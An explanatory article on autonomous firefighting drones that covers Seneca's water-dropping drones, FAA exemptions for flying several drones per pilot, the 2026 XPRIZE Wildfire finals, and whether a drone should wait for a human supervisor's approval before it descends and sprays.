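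These replies answer part of Stutler's objection, but not his request for data. His remark about water drops is based on fires big enough to need a large aircraft, and 60 gallons of water might well hold a single smouldering tree until a crew arrives. Landesberg told HeliOps that the company's tests show a set can knock down a fire in the riskiest 5%, but Seneca does not appear to have published those tests, and Cal Fire's trial in July lasted only one day.

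San Bernardino's fire chief, Dan Munsey, has set a measurable target of stopping 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet. A round fire of that size has a radius of about 54 centimetres. If the drones take ten minutes to arrive, the fire's edge must advance by less than about 5 centimetres a minute. A smouldering root may burn that slowly, but a grass fire in a breeze can cover 5 centimetres in a second. The county could therefore meet the target only for very slow fires or for those that start close to the drones. Ryan notes that the department has released no results showing whether the drones can meet the target.

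Aspen's five years of flights could supply the missing evidence. For every call, the department would need to record the fire's size when the first drone arrived and again when the first crew did. It should also publish the failures, since other departments are waiting to see whether the drones are worth buying.

### Three drones per pilot, or five

The FAA's Part 107 rules apply only to drones that weigh less than 55 pounds at takeoff, and a Seneca drone carries almost twice that weight in water. The FAA's *Section 44807* explains that the agency can allow heavier drones to fly by granting exemptions case by case. US law also counts firefighting as a government function, which may let a fire department take responsibility for the drone's airworthiness itself. The department would still need the FAA's permission to fly the drone out of sight.

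Seneca already has an exemption for fighting fires, No. 25122, under Part 137, the rules for aircraft that spray crops and dispense other substances. It lets one pilot fly up to three drones at once, provided the pilot keeps them in sight and a visual observer helps. A department relying on this exemption would therefore need two pilots to fly all five drones together, plus the observer and the person refilling the drones.

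In 2026 the company asked the FAA to raise the limit to five drones per pilot, allow flights out of sight, drop the observer requirement and add the 450-pound Argo-3. PolicyRisk's *Love of Fate Company Asks FAA to Bend Aviation Rules* (2026) summarises the official notice of the request. The FAA does not seem to have announced a decision, so one person supervising five of these drones out of sight remains a plan, at least under Seneca's exemption.

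The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA), which represents crop-spraying pilots, opposed the request. Seneca proposed to avoid other aircraft by staying below 200 feet near obstacles and by receiving the positions that other aircraft broadcast. NAAA (2026) argued that crop pilots also fly near obstacles at those heights, and that relying on broadcast positions alone is unsafe. It also complained that Seneca had filed its safety case confidentially, so outsiders could not assess it. The association has an interest in protecting its members' businesses from drones, but its point about height also applies at wildfires, where helicopters fly just as low.

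The NAAA worries most that an exemption for firefighting would set a precedent. Once the FAA has granted one exemption, it can grant similar ones without asking for public comment, so crop-spraying drones could soon get the same permission. The association would rather have the FAA settle such questions in Part 108, its general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A fire department can fairly reply that it should not have to wait for rules about parcel delivery, but it could meet much of the objection by accepting a condition that limits the exemption to firefighting.

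Aspen obtained its own FAA waiver in late October 2026. It allows flights up to 200 feet in Pitkin County, but not over populated areas. Someone must keep the drones in sight at all times, so the department cannot send one over a ridge unless somebody is on top or on the far side to watch it. Published reports do not include the number of drones one pilot may fly under the waiver.

Fisher would ideally use the drones on remote fires that nobody has reached yet, so these conditions rule out much of what he wants them for. Even across an open valley, a drone 12 feet wide seen from five miles away looks as small as a one-cent coin at 42 metres. Aspen hopes to widen the waiver if the drones prove useful, and for now it can practise on fires close to a road.

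### Ten minutes in the Alaskan forest

The XPRIZE Wildfire competition took a different approach to supervision. In June 2026, three teams brought systems to Nenana, Alaska, to find and put out small fires "without human intervention", according to XPRIZE's *Finals Testing Recap* (2026). Each team had to monitor a large area for eight hours, during which the organisers could set as many as three fires.

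In the XPRIZE Wildfire competition, a system had ten minutes to detect and suppress a fire and had to leave decoy fires alone. XPRIZE's *Finalist Teams Book* (2026) gives the area as 1,000 square kilometres, but the University of Bristol's *Bristol robotics experts reach global $5M XPRIZE Wildfire finals in Alaska* gives 700.

Nobody won the $3.5 million grand prize. The defence company Anduril came first and received $2.2 million, although it failed to detect either of its first two test fires (Mouallem, *How to win an XPRIZE*). T&D World's *XPRIZE and PG&E Award $3.5 Million to Teams to Advance Wildfire Detection* gives Anduril's first-place award as $1.2 million, so the other $1 million was presumably the separate bonus for accurate detection. The judges praised Anduril for connecting cameras, sensors and drones in one system.

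Dryad Networks, a German company, came second and won $800,000. Its network of 170 gas sensors raised the alarm, one drone checked the fire with cameras and another dropped the suppressant. Its *Dryad Wins International XPRIZE Wildfire Award for Autonomous Wildfire Detection and Suppression* (2026) claims that the system detected and verified the fire "in 12 minutes or less", ignored any decoys and hit the fire accurately. Twelve minutes would exceed the limit for the whole task, and an accurate hit does not necessarily put a fire out.

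AURA Foresight, which combined two former semi-finalists, won $500,000 for third place. T&D World reports that the team detected fires within the ten minutes, but mentions no successful suppression. The results suggest that the teams could automate each part of the job, but that none could yet do all of it reliably in the time allowed.

The phrase "without human intervention" also omits work that people did. Staff from the Alaska Center for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration managed the surrounding airspace throughout. The organisers chose a sparsely populated area, partly to reduce hazards on the ground, and lit the fires themselves. Before the drones took off, the organisers had already answered most of the questions a supervisor would ask, including whether anyone wanted the fire to burn. XPRIZE does not explain in its accounts whether someone could have stopped a drone in flight.

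The decoys were useful in the test because a system that attacks every warm object would waste its water. But a decoy only tests whether software can recognise a fire, and software could correctly recognise a campfire that does not need to be put out.

### When the drone gets there first

Seneca's drones should often reach a fire before any firefighter, which is the reason for buying them. When the software finds a hot spot among the trees, the first drone could descend and spray at once, or hover until a person has looked at the picture and approved.

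If a fire spreads outwards at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of its age. A fire that is ten minutes old will be about 10% larger after another 30 seconds, and more than twice as large after another five minutes. The fire therefore grows little if the supervisor answers promptly. If the supervisor is busy with another call, a fire that 60 gallons might have stopped could grow into one that needs engines and helicopters. The drone also uses up its battery while it hovers, waiting for an answer.

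A mistaken spray from one of these drones does less harm than one from a Black Hawk, because each drone carries only about 45 kilograms of water. Spraying a campfire would mostly annoy the campers, but it would also empty one of the five drones, which would then have to fly home to refill. The greater danger is that a drone about 10 by 12 feet across, with spinning rotors, descends to 15 feet above people who may not have noticed it. The drone should therefore need permission before it descends, not only before it sprays.

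The best reason to have a supervisor check the area before the drone acts is that a person may be hidden there. A thermal camera could miss someone under the trees or fail to distinguish them from the glare of the flames. A supervisor could miss them too, but may notice a tent or a parked car, or ask the dispatcher whether the caller is still there.

A planned burn is easier to handle before drones launch. KUNC's *Fighting fire with fire* (2025) describes how federal crews used a helicopter in spring 2025 to burn brush on a hillside minutes from expensive homes in Aspen. An automatic alarm would have correctly detected smoke, and drones that launched themselves would have flown towards the crews and the helicopter. A dispatcher with a list of the day's burns could decide not to send drones. If the drones launch themselves, somebody has to enter the burn as a no-fly zone that morning and remember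 to remove it afterwards.

Watching the fire offers hardly any protection against colliding with a crewed aircraft, because a helicopter can approach from behind the camera. The software should break off without waiting for permission when it detects a crewed aircraft. But it may not detect one that broadcasts nothing, so the dispatcher or the fire's air supervisor also needs to tell the drone's supervisor which aircraft are on their way. Ryan reports that San Bernardino County did not explain in its announcement how the drones would be coordinated with crewed aircraft. The county should settle this before the first flight.

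San Bernardino has also sent a piloted camera drone ahead of the engines when a caller reports smoke but does not know what is burning, according to Firehouse's *San Bernardino, CA, Fire Department Unveils New Drone*. A camera drone like this could remove much of the delay. It flew at 50 miles an hour, so it would reach a fire five miles away in six minutes if it had the range. If it left at the same time as Seneca's drones, the supervisor would have four minutes to look for people and decide before the first water arrived. Dryad's system also sends a camera drone first, but leaves the decision to software.

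Waiting for approval is therefore the better rule when a fire service can get a camera to a fire early and has someone free to look at the picture. It is harder to justify when a lightning storm starts a dozen fires in an hour, because one supervisor may have to check pictures from several drones while they hover. In that case, the fire chief could approve spraying in advance, until sunrise, for a marked block of forest that rangers have closed and searched. The drones would still have to hold off spraying if they detected a person or an aircraft. Before a ground crew or a helicopter entered the block, someone would have to cancel the approval and wait for every drone to confirm the cancellation, since a drone that had lost its link might not have received it.
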